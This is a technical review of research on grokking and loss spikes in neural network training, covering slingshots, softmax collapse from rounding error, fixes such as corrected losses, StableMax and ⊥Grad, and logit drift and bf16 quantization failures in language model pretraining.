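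In Wu's example run, the LLC and test loss were high before the slingshot and low immediately afterwards. When Wu repeated the run from the same seed with optimizer resets, both ended higher. Wu interpreted the fall as a move from a complex solution that memorizes the examples to a simpler one that generalizes. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes grokking in quadratic networks as a transition from a basin with a higher LLC to one with a lower LLC. In this account, the LLC determines which basin is statistically preferred, but the optimizer determines whether and when the network moves between them. A lower LLC after a slingshot therefore fits the theory, but it doesn't show that the network needed a slingshot to reach the lower-LLC basin.

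The LLC has an advantage over curvature and weight norms as evidence of reorganization, because rescaling a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights in opposite directions can change both of those but not the exact LLC. In practice, though, researchers estimate the LLC by sampling randomly around the current weights, and the result can depend on the sampler's settings. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) calls the measurement "extremely non-trivial" and tunes those settings for stability. An estimate that changes just as the weight norm jumps needs particular care. Even an accurately measured fall in the LLC doesn't show what the new solution is, since the network might still be memorizing the examples in a simpler way.

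A lower test loss is also weak evidence of a new mechanism. A network that answers at chance, with a logit margin of 10 on its correct answers and −10 on its wrong ones, has an average cross-entropy of 5. Halving all its logits lowers the average to 2.5 without changing any answer. The log ratio is −0.69, a larger fall than Wu's median for slingshots.

On parity, accuracy would be more informative than on most tasks. To do better than chance over all possible inputs, a network's answers must depend jointly on all three relevant bits. But even perfect accuracy doesn't determine how the network computes the answer. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, give exact constructions with eight, six and four hidden units. The eight-unit version has one unit for each combination of the three bits. The four-unit version uses only their sum X and a unit whose output is always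 1:

```
f = 1 + 2·relu(X − 1) − relu(X + 1) − relu(−X − 1)
```

When X is −3, −1, 1 or 3, f is −1, 1, −1 or 1, which is always the correct product.

Merrill and colleagues trained wider networks on the same 40-bit task, using hinge loss and SGD with weight decay. To find which hidden units mattered, they removed the units with the smallest incoming weights until the predictions changed. After grokking, six or eight units reproduced the whole network's predictions in each of five runs. These numbers match two of the constructions, but they inferred the method from the number of units and called this speculation. Checking which combinations of the three bits activate each unit would be a more direct test.

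The weights of these units began to grow rapidly slightly before the network generalized. Wu's network could also have started building its solution before a slingshot, and the jump could have only made that solution visible in the test loss. Wu did not report examining individual hidden units. Running the same removal test on checkpoints from before and after a slingshot would show whether the same units controlled the predictions in both.

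## Grokking when the spikes are removed

Wu's comparison between slingshots and random jumps did not show whether a network needs any jump to generalize. Removing the spikes tests this more directly. Networks with weight decay have usually generalized at least as well after researchers removed the spikes, but the results conflict for networks without weight decay.

### Accuracy steps on modular division

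The main evidence that spikes help comes from experiments on division modulo 97. Liu and colleagues found that test accuracy rose in steps, one for each spike, and reached 100% after 500,000 training steps. They suggest that each spike pushes the network out of its current low-loss region, and that it may then settle in a flatter one that generalizes better.

The network's predictions are almost random at the spike, so the gain must come afterwards, while the network fits its training data again. During the calm phase before a spike, the network can learn very little because rounding has removed the correct class's gradient on most examples (softmax collapse). Those gradients return after the spike. A network that never lost them might make the same progress without a spike.

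Liu and colleagues list a single random seed for their arithmetic experiments. They also list 100,000 training steps, so the run that reached 100% after 500,000 steps can't have used exactly the listed settings. They removed the spikes in several ways, such as computing the loss in 64-bit arithmetic, but they discuss the effect on the loss and the norms, not on test accuracy.

### Correcting the loss

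Barron and colleagues made the missing comparison on other tasks. Their corrected loss keeps the correct class's gradient from rounding to zero, which eliminates the spikes without changing the optimizer. It is therefore a better test than raising Adam's ε, which also shortens the optimizer's steps.

The experiment used a one-layer transformer without LayerNorm, trained on half of the addition table modulo 31 for 10,000 passes through the data, with a weight decay of 1. With the standard loss in 32-bit arithmetic, the network repeatedly hit the rounding limit and lost progress before recovering. With the corrected loss, it grokked faster on all five random seeds. If the two losses were equally good, the corrected one would be faster on all five seeds about one time in 32.

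The final test accuracies, in percent, cover three to five seeds each:

| Loss | ε = 10⁻⁸ | ε = 10⁻¹² | ε = 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected, fp32 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 99.6 ± 0.7 | 99.0 ± 2.3 |
| Standard, fp32 | 94.3 ± 5.4 | 96.4 ± 5.1 | 96.5 ± 4.3 |
| Standard, bf16 | 93.3 ± 7.4 | 94.9 ± 4.9 | 94.2 ± 8.3 |
| Standard, fp64 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 100.0 ± 0.1 | 97.2 ± 3.2 |
| Zero-sum projection, fp32 | 97.9 ± 3.2 | 48.9 ± 2.6 | 49.3 ± 2.5 |

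In fp32, final accuracy is 2.5 to 5.7 percentage points higher with the corrected loss, but this gap is about as large as the variation between seeds. The final accuracy of a spiking network also depends on whether training stopped during a dip. The faster grokking on every seed is therefore stronger evidence than the final accuracies.

The fp64 results suggest that the correction helps only by avoiding the rounding error. In fp64, the standard loss did as well as the corrected one at the two larger values of ε, where the margin stays below the fp64 limit. It lost some accuracy only at ε = 10⁻¹⁶, where the margin reaches that limit.

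Barron and colleagues found the same pattern on four tasks at ε = 10⁻¹². Two were addition modulo 31 and modulo 113, with a weight decay of 1. For the other two, a² + b² and a³ + b, both modulo 97, they trained small fully connected networks with a weight decay of 0.2. On all four tasks, the standard loss in fp32 spiked at the rounding limit, while models trained with the corrected loss reached 100% test accuracy.

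Without weight decay, the difference was much larger. On a² + b² with ε = 10⁻¹⁶, a spike around step 1,250 cut accuracy from 61% to 23%, while the corrected version went on to reach 85%. On a³ + b, a spike cut accuracy from 60% to 21%. The network had therefore done most of its learning before the first spike. Barron and colleagues call the spike destructive, but they give no later accuracy for the standard version, so it may have partly recovered.

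### Rounding errors without spikes

The corrected loss removes both the spikes and the rounding error that causes them. The improvement could mean that spikes are harmful, or that softmax collapse is harmful and spikes partly undo it. Prieto and colleagues suggested the second, since a slingshot might move a network out of full collapse.

Testing this requires a network with the rounding error but no spikes. Zero-sum projection comes close because it prevents the spikes without correcting the rounding error. At ε = 10⁻¹², networks with this projection reached 48.9% test accuracy, compared with 96.4% for networks trained with the standard loss, which have the same rounding error but also spikes.

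Barron and colleagues attribute the poor result to the projection, which gives the correct logit only a small part of its proper gradient. But the projection subtracts the same number from every logit gradient, so the differences between them stay the same, and softmax depends only on differences between logits. For logits of 9, −9 and −9, the gap between the gradients on the correct logit and a wrong one is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ with the standard loss, with or without the projection, and 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ with the corrected loss. The projection removes the shared drift, and with it the spikes, but in the last layer it separates the classes about as strongly as the standard loss does after collapse.

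The final margins support the idea that spikes undo the collapse. At ε = 10⁻¹², the projected networks ended at a margin of 18.9, above the fp32 limit of 16.6, so many of their examples probably stayed collapsed. The standard networks ended at 15.1, below the limit. In bf16, the standard loss also kept margins close to the limit, and accuracy was 93% to 95%, although Barron and colleagues describe those runs as stalling instead of spiking repeatedly. To grok, a network may therefore only need its examples to keep recovering from collapse, with or without a large spike.

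At ε = 10⁻⁸, the projected networks did about as well as the standard ones. Their margins had stopped at 17.0, only slightly above the limit. So spikes seem to help mainly when rounding would otherwise stop most of the learning, and correcting the loss helps more than spikes do.

### Damping the spikes

Itin left the loss uncorrected and tried optimizers that shorten their steps when gradients become large. He trained the one-layer transformer from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) on addition modulo 113. Each run lasted 50,000 steps and used 30% of the pairs for training, with the full training set in every batch.

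He compared ordinary AdamW with four modified versions. Gradient clipping scales a gradient down if its norm exceeds 1. VRAdam shortens every step when the average gradient m is large. The other two use what Itin calls a cubic map, which shortens each weight matrix's step according to the size of its average gradient relative to a reference value. A smaller setting k makes the map stronger. The table gives the result for each of three seeds:

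| Method | Steps to 95% test accuracy, weight decay 1 | Largest later training loss, weight decay 1 | Largest later training loss, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 20,400 / 14,600 / 14,500 | 0.71 / 0.21 / 0.57 | 2.62 / 5.43 / 4.16 |
| Clipping | 21,900 / 14,200 / 18,400 | 0.14 / 0.04 / 0.15 | 0.24 / 1.62 / 0.15 |
| VRAdam | 19,900 / 12,700 / 15,500 | 0.45 / 0.05 / 0.61 | 1.72 / 22 / 4.77 |
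| Cubic map, k = 1 | 21,100 / 11,400 / 15,600 | 0.04 / 0.23 / 0.13 | 0.10 / 546 / 0.12 |
| Cubic map, k = 4 | 18,000 / 12,600 / 13,100 | 0.37 / 0.02 / 0.33 | 190 / 6.47 / 58 |

With weight decay, all 15 runs grokked. Clipping and the stronger cubic map lowered the median peak loss about fourfold, from 0.57 to 0.14 and 0.13. The median time to grok rose from 14,600 steps to 18,400 with clipping and 15,600 with the cubic map, but both are within the range of AdamW's three seeds. The seed mattered more than the method, since the first seed was the slowest with every optimizer.

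Across the 15 runs, Itin found no significant correlation between peak loss and the time to grok (0.22, p = 0.43). If spikes drove grokking, runs with larger spikes should grok sooner. When he counted only peaks before grokking, the correlation was 0.50 (p = 0.06), so larger spikes went with later grokking. Part of this correlation is expected, because a run that takes longer to grok has more time to produce a large peak.

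This evidence is weaker than Barron and colleagues' because the spikes were smaller but still present. All four modified methods respond to the size of the gradient. After softmax collapse, the first gradient to return is tiny, and it produces a large update only because Adam divides it by a small denominator. If the spikes were slingshots, these methods could therefore act only once the loss had begun to rise.

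The spikes with weight decay were also mild. The largest peaked at a loss of 0.71, while guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.7. The spikes Liu and colleagues observed on division took the network back to guessing. Itin also chose his measure of spike size after looking at the curves, and with three seeds per method he could easily have missed a moderate delay in grokking.

Without weight decay, the spikes were often much larger, but no run grokked, and test accuracy never exceeded 27%. Large spikes were therefore not enough to cause grokking, and the runs with small spikes, whose loss stayed below 0.25, failed too. The runs may have been too short to test Thilak and colleagues' claim. In their default run on division, validation accuracy didn't begin to rise until after 100,000 steps, although their batches were smaller.

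### Generalizing without regularization

Prieto and colleagues found two ways to make networks generalize without weight decay by addressing the causes of softmax collapse. They trained small fully connected networks on addition modulo 113. When they used 40% of the pairs for training with the standard loss, performance on test examples did not improve. With more training data, test accuracy began to rise but stopped when collapse set in. It stopped earliest in fp16, later in fp32, and latest in fp64.

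They also imitated the collapse in a network that was generalizing normally, by multiplying the correct class's logit by zero from epoch 6,000 on. Learning stopped in much the same way. But besides removing the correct logit's gradient, this intervention raises the gradients on the wrong logits, which a real collapse leaves unchanged. In the example with logits 9, −9 and −9, they rise about 8,000-fold.

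Their first remedy, StableMax, replaces the exponential in softmax with a function that grows more slowly:

```
s(x) = x + 1         if x ≥ 0
s(x) = 1/(1 − x)     if x < 0
probability of class k = s(z_k) / Σ_j s(z_j)
```

For logits of 9, −9 and −9, the values of s are 10, 0.1 and 0.1. The correct class gets a probability of 0.98, and fp32 can add 0.2 to 10 without trouble. The logits would reach the fp32 rounding limit at about 5,800, −5,800 and −5,800. With this change, the networks grokked on modular addition, modular multiplication and sparse parity without regularization.

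StableMax also changes the loss, so it can't cleanly test whether rounding alone prevented grokking. When the logits are z, −z and −z, the StableMax loss falls roughly as 2/z² as z grows, while ordinary cross-entropy falls exponentially. Gradients therefore stay much larger late in training, which could speed up generalization even with perfect arithmetic. Barron and colleagues found that, with weight decay, StableMax reached between 95.6% and 97.3% test accuracy in fp32, below their corrected loss at every ε. In one of Prieto and colleagues' comparisons outside grokking tasks, StableMax lowered an image classifier's ImageNet accuracy from 69.3% to 65.9%.

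The second remedy targets the growth of the logits. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can lower the loss just by scaling up its logits. In a network with three layers and no biases, making every weight 1% larger makes every logit about 3% larger. With two classes and a margin of 10, this cuts the loss by about a quarter without changing any predictions. Prieto and colleagues call this naïve loss minimization. In the output layers of their networks, the cosine similarity between the updates and the direction that scales up the weights reached 0.9.

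Their method, ⊥Grad, removes the part of the gradient g that points along the weights θ:

```
g⊥ = g − ((θ·g)/(θ·θ))·θ
```

For weights (3, 4) and gradient (−1, −1), the dot product is −7 and the squared norm of the weights is 25. Removing the part of the gradient parallel to the weights leaves (−0.16, 0.12), which is perpendicular to the weights and about a seventh as long as the original gradient.

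On subtraction modulo 113, a transformer trained by SGD with ⊥Grad reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. In another comparison, training with ⊥Grad led to generalization sooner than training with the best weight-decay setting. Training and test accuracy rose almost together, without the long delay that defines grokking. The delay also disappeared when Prieto and colleagues represented each number as a random string of 14 bits, which made the training data harder to memorize.

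These results are evidence against the idea that networks without regularization need slingshots to generalize. Thilak and colleagues saw grokking almost exclusively in runs with slingshots, but softmax collapse under the standard loss may have stopped learning in the runs without them. Neither remedy relies on a spike to restart learning.

### A spike as an accidental learning-rate cut

Barron and colleagues argue that the effect of a spike depends on what controls the weight norm. With LayerNorm just before the output layer and no weight decay, a spike that increases the norm of the earlier weights acts like a cut in the learning rate, which could improve test accuracy. For example, if the norm grows by 50%, each later Adam step changes the direction of those weights by a third less.

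With weight decay, the norm is already under control, so in their account the spike only disrupts training. With neither weight decay nor LayerNorm, larger weights change the outputs, and the spike does damage without any useful cut in the learning rate. The results so far cover these combinations:

| Weight decay | LayerNorm before output | ε | Task and study | Test accuracy with spikes | Test accuracy without spikes |
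|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 10⁻⁸ | Division mod 97, Thilak and colleagues | Generalizes late in training | No grokking in 500,000 steps, with ε raised to 10⁻⁵ |
| None | Off in the main runs | 10⁻⁸ | Division mod 97, Liu and colleagues | Rises in steps to 100% | No figure |
| None | No | 10⁻¹⁶ | a² + b² mod 97, Barron and colleagues | Falls from 61% to 23% | 85% |
| 0.2 | No | 10⁻¹² | a² + b² and a³ + b mod 97, Barron and colleagues | No figure | 100% |
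| 1 | No | 10⁻⁸ | Addition mod 31, Barron and colleagues | 94% | 100% |
| 1 | No | 10⁻¹⁶ | Addition mod 31, Barron and colleagues | 96.5% | 99% |

The learning-rate explanation covers only the case in the first row, and Barron and colleagues report no experiment of their own with LayerNorm and without weight decay. Thilak and colleagues removed the spikes in this case by raising ε, so training the same network with the corrected loss would be a fairer test. If the explanation is right, accuracy should improve less without spikes.

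The norm that Thilak and colleagues plotted can't confirm the explanation either, because they tracked the weights of the last layer, which comes after the LayerNorm. Growth in those weights makes the predictions more confident. The learning-rate cut would come from growth in the earlier layers' weights.

Lowering the learning rate also seems unlikely to move a network to a new solution by itself. In experiments by Kodryan and colleagues, only a much higher effective learning rate moved a converged network to a region where it generalized better. A lower rate might help the network settle after the spike has moved it, in which case the movement would matter too.

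The second row of the table is hard to reconcile with the explanation. Liu and colleagues turned LayerNorm off in their main arithmetic experiments and used no weight decay, yet in one run accuracy rose with each spike. If that run also had LayerNorm off, generalization can improve after spikes without the learning-rate effect.

The settings differ in other ways that could explain the conflict. The destructive spikes on a² + b² happened with ε = 10⁻¹⁶, at which Adam turns a steady gradient of 10⁻¹⁵ into 91% of a full step. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the same gradient produces a ten-millionth of a full step. The accuracies may also have been measured at different moments. A fall to 23% at a spike could have been followed by a rise, while the steps on division show the accuracy after the network had recovered.

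### The circuit behind grokked addition

Test accuracy doesn't show when a network built the mechanism that lets it generalize. For addition, Nanda and colleagues worked out the mechanism in detail. Their transformer places each number on a circle, so that adding two numbers corresponds to adding two angles. For a frequency w, which is a multiple of 2π/113, it represents the number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa). It then combines the two inputs using the rule

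```
cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
```

and a similar rule for the sine. The score for each possible answer c is a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over a few frequencies. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder.

Using several frequencies puts the correct answer's score further above the others. With a single frequency of 2π/113, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbor scores 0.998. Adding frequencies 20 and 45 times as high, with equal weights, raises the correct answer's score to 3 and lowers its neighbor's to 0.64.

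Nanda and colleagues used these frequencies to define two progress measures, which track the mechanism while ordinary test accuracy is still low:

- **Restricted loss** keeps only the parts of the logits that come from the important frequencies. It falls as the circuit becomes able to solve the task by itself.
- **Excluded loss** removes those parts and measures the loss on the training data. It rises as the network comes to rely on the circuit and less on memorized answers.

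The measures showed that most of the circuit formed gradually, before the sudden jump in test accuracy. The network first memorized its training examples. It then built the circuit over a long period in which the ordinary training and test losses hardly changed. Finally, in a phase called cleanup, weight decay removed most of the memorized solution and test accuracy rose sharply.

The accuracy steps on division could have a similar explanation. A spike might disrupt a memorized solution and let an existing circuit determine more of the answers, or the network might build the circuit while it recovers. Test accuracy would rise in both cases, but if the circuit already existed, the restricted loss would have fallen before the spike. Both measures could jump during the spike because the weights have moved, so it is more useful to compare the calm phases before and after it.

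There is already good evidence that the addition circuit can form without slingshots. Barron and colleagues report that Nanda and colleagues computed their loss in fp64, which keeps rounding errors from causing spikes at ordinary margins. So the best-known example of a mechanism forming during grokking comes from training that avoided this instability, although it used weight decay.

Weight decay may not be necessary for such a structure either. Prieto and colleagues examined the output weights of a network that had grokked addition with StableMax and no weight decay. The weights were concentrated in a few frequencies, much as in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied. Prieto and colleagues call their results "very superficial", and they did not test whether the network depended on these frequencies by removing them.

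Liu et al., Barron et al., Itin, and Prieto et al. do not report tracking a circuit through a slingshot. Itin's experiments would be a convenient place to start, since he used the same transformer and task as Nanda et al. The progress measures require knowing which frequencies the trained network uses, so someone would have to save checkpoints during training and calculate the measures afterwards.

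Division modulo a prime can be treated as subtraction, because every nonzero number is a power of one fixed number and dividing two numbers means subtracting their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 6 is 3³ and 2 is 3², so 6 divided by 2 is 3¹, or 3. Researchers could therefore look for frequencies in the exponents instead of in the numbers. If the division network uses a circuit based on these frequencies, the same two measures would show whether it formed before the accuracy steps.

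## Output logit growth and delayed loss spikes in language model training

Rounding errors cause slingshots when they arise in the loss on examples that the network already predicts with near certainty. They can also destabilize language models, whose logits can grow so large that a low-precision format can't represent the differences between them. Much of that growth is a shift common to all the logits, which would have no effect in exact arithmetic.

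### A shift that changes no prediction

The last layer of a language model is an output matrix with one row eᵢ for each token in the vocabulary. The logit zᵢ of token i is the product of its row and the hidden state h, the vector that the earlier layers produce. Adding any vector c to every row gives

```
(eᵢ + c)·h = zᵢ + c·h
```

The extra term c·h is the same for every token, and softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the probabilities stay the same. For example, let h be (2, 1) and let the rows for three tokens be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The logits are 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding c = (10, −5) to every row raises the logits to 17, 16 and 15 and the norm of the matrix from 1.4 to 19.7, but the probabilities don't change.

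The gradients don't change either. The gradient on row i is (pᵢ − yᵢ)·h, where pᵢ is the token's probability and yᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. The shift affects none of these. The gradient that flows back into the earlier layers is

```
Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)·(eᵢ + c) = Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)·eᵢ + c·Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)
```

The last sum is zero because the probabilities and the targets each add up to 1. So this function-preserving change doesn't affect later training, whereas rescaling a ReLU unit does, because it makes the output more sensitive to some weights.

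The result holds only if nothing else in training depends on the size of the rows. Weight decay and any penalty on large logits both depend on it. Some models also use the rows of the output matrix to represent their input tokens (weight tying), so the shift would change their first layer's input.

### How Adam moves the average row

Let μ be the average row of the output matrix and h the final hidden state. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) points out that the average logit is then μ·h, so a drift in μ can shift all the logits together. Plain gradient descent can't move μ, because the gradients on the rows add up to zero. Adam can move it, and *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk, 2025) identified Adam's second-moment estimate v as a cause.

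Adam's running average of the gradient, m, still adds up to zero over the vocabulary. But Adam divides each entry by its own √v, which depends strongly on how often the token occurs. A rare token usually has small gradients and therefore a small v, so Adam enlarges its steps relative to those of common tokens. An invented example with three tokens and one column of the matrix shows the effect:

| Token | m | √v | Adam's step |
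|---|---|---|---|
| Common | −0.010 | 0.1 | +0.10η |
| Common | 0.009 | 0.1 | −0.09η |
| Rare | 0.001 | 0.002 | −0.50η |
| Sum | 0 | | −0.49η |

Although the gradients cancel, the average row moves by −0.16η in this column. If all three tokens had the same v, the steps would cancel too. This drift does not depend on rounding, unlike the drift before a slingshot, which begins only after softmax collapse.

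### Delayed failures

Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, asked how a drift that is harmless in theory could ruin a training run. They trained language models with 28 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using higher learning rates than usual to reproduce the instabilities of larger models.

Chen and colleagues trained models with 404 million parameters on 96 billion tokens, about 12 times the compute-optimal amount for that size. Two runs with different learning rates had nearly identical losses for most of training. Then the evaluation loss of the run with the higher learning rate began to rise steadily and never recovered. They call such failures time-bomb spikes. The output logits had been growing well before the loss rose, and grew most at high learning rates. In models with 28 million parameters, the problem appeared in runs of 16 billion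 tokens, but runs of 4 billion tokens ended too early to show it.

To test the role of rounding, Chen and colleagues varied the precision of the output layer alone, in models with 28 million parameters trained on 16 billion tokens. The rest of the network always used bf16 mixed precision, which stores weights in fp32 but multiplies them in bf16. For the output layer, they compared this setting with full fp32 and with "true" bf16, which also stores the weights and Adam's averages in bf16. They counted a run as a failure if three consecutive evaluations in its second half were at least 0.01 above the best loss so far. The table gives the number of failures among five seeds:

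| Output layer | η = 0.001 | η = 0.003 | η = 0.01 | η = 0.03 | η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run | 0 of 5 |
| bf16 mixed | Not run | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| bf16 true | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The norm of the logits grew in all three settings, including fp32, so growth alone did not cause the failures. In the two bf16 settings, Chen and colleagues also measured the quantization error, which is the typical difference between the logits the model used and the same logits recomputed in fp32. This error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure.

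Fp32 and bf16 mixed both store the weights in fp32, so comparing them isolates the effect of rounding during computation. True bf16 also loses far more of the small updates. A weight of 0.1 stays the same if the update is below about 0.0002, compared with 4 × 10⁻⁹ in fp32. Lost updates may therefore partly explain the earlier failures in true bf16.

### Why large logits lose information

In bf16, the gap between neighboring numbers grows from about 0.008 between 1 and 2 to 1 between 128 and 256, and to 8 between 1,024 and 2,048. Chen and colleagues give the example of two tokens with logits 0 and 1, which have probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73. Shifting both logits by −1,025 gives −1,025 and −1,024, and bf16 rounds both to −1,024, so the model gives each token a probability of 0.5. Softmax code subtracts the largest logit before exponentiating, but rounding has already erased the difference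 between the logits.

The effect of rounding therefore depends on the average logit relative to the spread of the logits around it. If the average is 200 and the spread is 5, rounding can move a logit by 0.5, which changes that token's odds by a factor of up to 1.65. With the same spread and an average of zero, most logits would be between -8 and 8, where rounding moves them by at most 0.016. In the experiments, the quantization error relative to the spread rose with the ratio of average logit to spread at every learning rate tested.

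A log of the output matrix's norm or the average logit would show large changes long before the loss rose. This drift would not directly affect the predictions, but it would be a sign of a growing risk of failure.

### What the fixes have in common

Several changes to training prevent the delayed failures by limiting the growth of the logits:

- **Z-loss** adds a penalty of 0.0001·(log Z)² to the loss, where Z is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. The developers of PaLM introduced it. Shifting every logit by 100 also shifts log Z by 100, so if log Z starts at zero, the shift costs 1 nat.
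- **Centering** subtracts the average row from every row after each step. Stollenwerk and colleagues proposed it, along with a softer version that penalizes the squared length of the average row.
- **SGD with momentum**, used for the output layer only, has no v, so its updates add up to zero and the average row stays put. Chen and colleagues proposed this and kept AdamW for the rest of the network.

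An fp32 output layer lets the logits grow but represents them more accurately. This option adds the most compute, because the output layer is one of the largest matrix multiplications in the model.

The corrected cross-entropy of Barron and colleagues provides another comparison. It avoids softmax collapse but doesn't stop Adam's drift or recover digits already lost in the logits. These are the results for the models with 28 million parameters at a learning rate of 0.1:

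| Output layer and loss | Logit norm | Quantization error | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 mixed, standard loss | Grows | Grows by orders of magnitude | 5 of 5 |
| bf16 mixed with z-loss, centering or SGD with momentum | Grows much less | Stays bounded | 0 of 5 for each |
| fp32, standard loss | Grows | Absent by definition | 0 of 5 |
| bf16 mixed, corrected loss | Grows | Grows | 0 of 5 |
| bf16 true, corrected loss | Grows | Grows | 5 of 5, but later |

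These runs had no weight decay or weight tying, so in exact arithmetic centering would not have changed the predictions or the gradients. Its benefit must therefore come from reducing rounding errors.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the fixes all work by limiting the quantization error. But in bf16 mixed precision, the corrected loss prevented failure in all five runs even though the quantization error kept growing and stayed well above its level with z-loss. A large error in the logits was therefore not enough to cause a failure within 16 billion tokens, though longer runs might still have failed. Rounding inside the loss seems to have contributed to the failures with the standard loss. The result in true bf16 shows that correcting the loss isn't always enough.

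Stollenwerk and colleagues had already blamed rounding but did not test higher precision because it requires more computing resources. They compared fixes in models with 16 to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates, and scored each fix by how far the final loss rose above its best value, averaged over the learning rates. For the largest model without weight tying, the score was 0.41 with no fix, 0.25 with weight decay, 0.11 with z-loss, 0.07 with each logit smoothly capped at 30, and 0.06 with centering. They caution against reading much into small differences because divergence is partly random.

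In the sweep with 404 million parameters, Chen and colleagues also tuned Adam's settings for the output layer. At the highest learning rate, 0.3, every version with AdamW on that layer still failed, including those with centering or z-loss. Centering completely removes the drift of the average row, so that drift can't be the only problem at that learning rate. SGD with momentum remained stable. In true bf16, however, SGD ended at a noticeably higher loss than centering or z-loss.

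### Fast spikes

Chen and colleagues also studied sudden loss spikes from which training usually recovers. These spikes occurred in models whose normalization layers had no learnable gains. A gain is a number that multiplies one component of the normalized activations.

Most of the height of a fast spike came from a few tokens with losses above 100 nats. If 0.2% of the tokens in a batch each have a loss of 100 nats, they add 0.2 nats to the average loss. At the peak of one spike, a 162-million-parameter model had to complete "Command" as "Commandery". It gave the unrelated ending "ible" a logit of 782, and the loss on the correct ending was 610 nats. When Chen and colleagues replaced "Command" with a comma and kept the same target, the loss fell to 12.7 nats.

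The average logit also swung sharply during fast spikes, but these errors came from changes in the differences between logits, not from a shift common to all of them. In the "Commandery" example, the standard deviation of the logits was 122. After the replacement, it was 6.9, which is typical of normal training steps.

Chen and colleagues tried three ways of preventing the spikes. Masking as little as the top 0.2% of tokens by loss hid the major spikes but made training converge to a higher loss. Skipping a batch with an unusually high loss or restoring an earlier optimizer state only postponed the next spike. PaLM's developers replayed the batches from around an earlier spike, starting from a different checkpoint, and saw no spike, so the cause must lie at least partly in the model's weights or in Adam's averages.

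Learnable gains worked much better. In five pairs of runs that shared a seed and differed only in the gains, every run without gains had fast spikes, while every run with them trained smoothly and had much less logit growth. The comparison doesn't show why the gains help, and delayed failures still occurred in models that had them. Chen and colleagues varied the precision only when studying the delayed failures, so it is unclear whether rounding contributes to the fast spikes.

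The number of loss spikes does not reliably indicate lasting damage. Chen and colleagues used the spike score from the OLMo 2 language model project, which is the percentage of steps whose loss is more than seven standard deviations from the average over the previous 1,000 steps. For models with 404 million parameters trained at a learning rate of 0.15, the average score over five seeds was 0.085 with AdamW alone and 0.106 with z-loss, a difference much smaller than the variation between seeds. But the final evaluation loss was 3.92 with AdamW alone and 3.21 with z-loss.

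### A more precise loss and larger logits

Liu and colleagues had traced slingshots to rounding error in the loss, and they expected the same error to drive logit growth in language models. They trained a model with 110 million parameters on 13 billion tokens of web text, following the setup of Stollenwerk and colleagues. Softmax collapse did occur, and in each batch of about 130,000 tokens, roughly 4,000 had a loss of exactly zero, often in fixed phrases such as "example.org".

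Computing the loss in fp64 made the logits grow more, with the average logit reaching 498 after 100,000 steps, compared with 183 with the standard loss. Liu and colleagues attribute the growth to unequal token frequencies. In their account, common tokens give the output matrix a large average row, and this row and the hidden states then reinforce each other in the same direction. Rounding in the loss pushes the two in opposite directions, which partly limits the growth. Removing the average row stabilized the logits.

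Unequal frequencies produce this drift through Adam's v, which turns differences in frequency into differences in step size. They can't produce it by themselves, since plain gradient descent never moves the average row.

This result is compatible with the precision experiments of Chen and colleagues, who made the logits themselves more precise, while Liu and colleagues changed only the precision of the loss. In both studies the logits kept growing at higher precision, so rounding isn't necessary for the growth. Both also found that removing the average row keeps the logits under control. A more precise loss could increase the rounding error in the logits. If the output layer produces them in bf16, neighboring values are 1 apart around 183 and 2 apart around 498, and computing the loss more precisely can't restore the lost digits.

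The results are less consistent on whether a more accurate loss speeds up the growth. In true bf16, the logit norm with the corrected loss stayed close to that with the standard loss until late in training, with a gap far smaller than the 2.7-fold difference between 183 and 498. The studies used different models, learning rates and software, and Liu and colleagues report only one figure for each version of the loss.

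Studies also still disagree about whether logits rise or fall. Wortsman and colleagues reported in 2023 that the average logit in their small models fell rapidly toward negative infinity. Liu and colleagues tried to reproduce this with models of 19 and 150 million parameters, first in PyTorch and then in the JAX-based code that the earlier study had used. They did not see the fall, and in their own runs the logits rose. They suspect that the earlier result depends on running JAX and its Flax library on Google's TPU chips, or on details missing from the paper.

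As supporting evidence, they say that limiting logit growth is discussed only for models connected with Google. That is not quite right, since Stollenwerk and colleagues list OLMo 2, Chameleon and Baichuan 2 among the models trained with z-loss or a variant of it. Chen and colleagues also used JAX and Flax, but they ran their 404-million-parameter sweep on Nvidia chips and still saw delayed failures. The failures therefore don't require TPUs, although this doesn't settle the question of direction. Direction doesn't affect rounding, because the gap between neighboring numbers depends only on their magnitude.

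### Training stages and loss spikes in open checkpoints

Published model checkpoints allow researchers to study whether a loss spike has lasting effects. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) analyzed 50 training runs, ten at each of five model sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. Only two runs had loss spikes, seeds 3 and 4 of the largest size. They were also the only runs whose final accuracy on any of four benchmarks was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size.

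The benchmark scores of these two runs dropped suddenly during training, and their final deficit means that at least part of the drop persisted. Seed 4 was probably damaged more than seed 3. In a regression relating each run's final accuracy to its training history, the coefficient was −2.80 for seed 4, −0.57 for seed 3, and positive for all the others.

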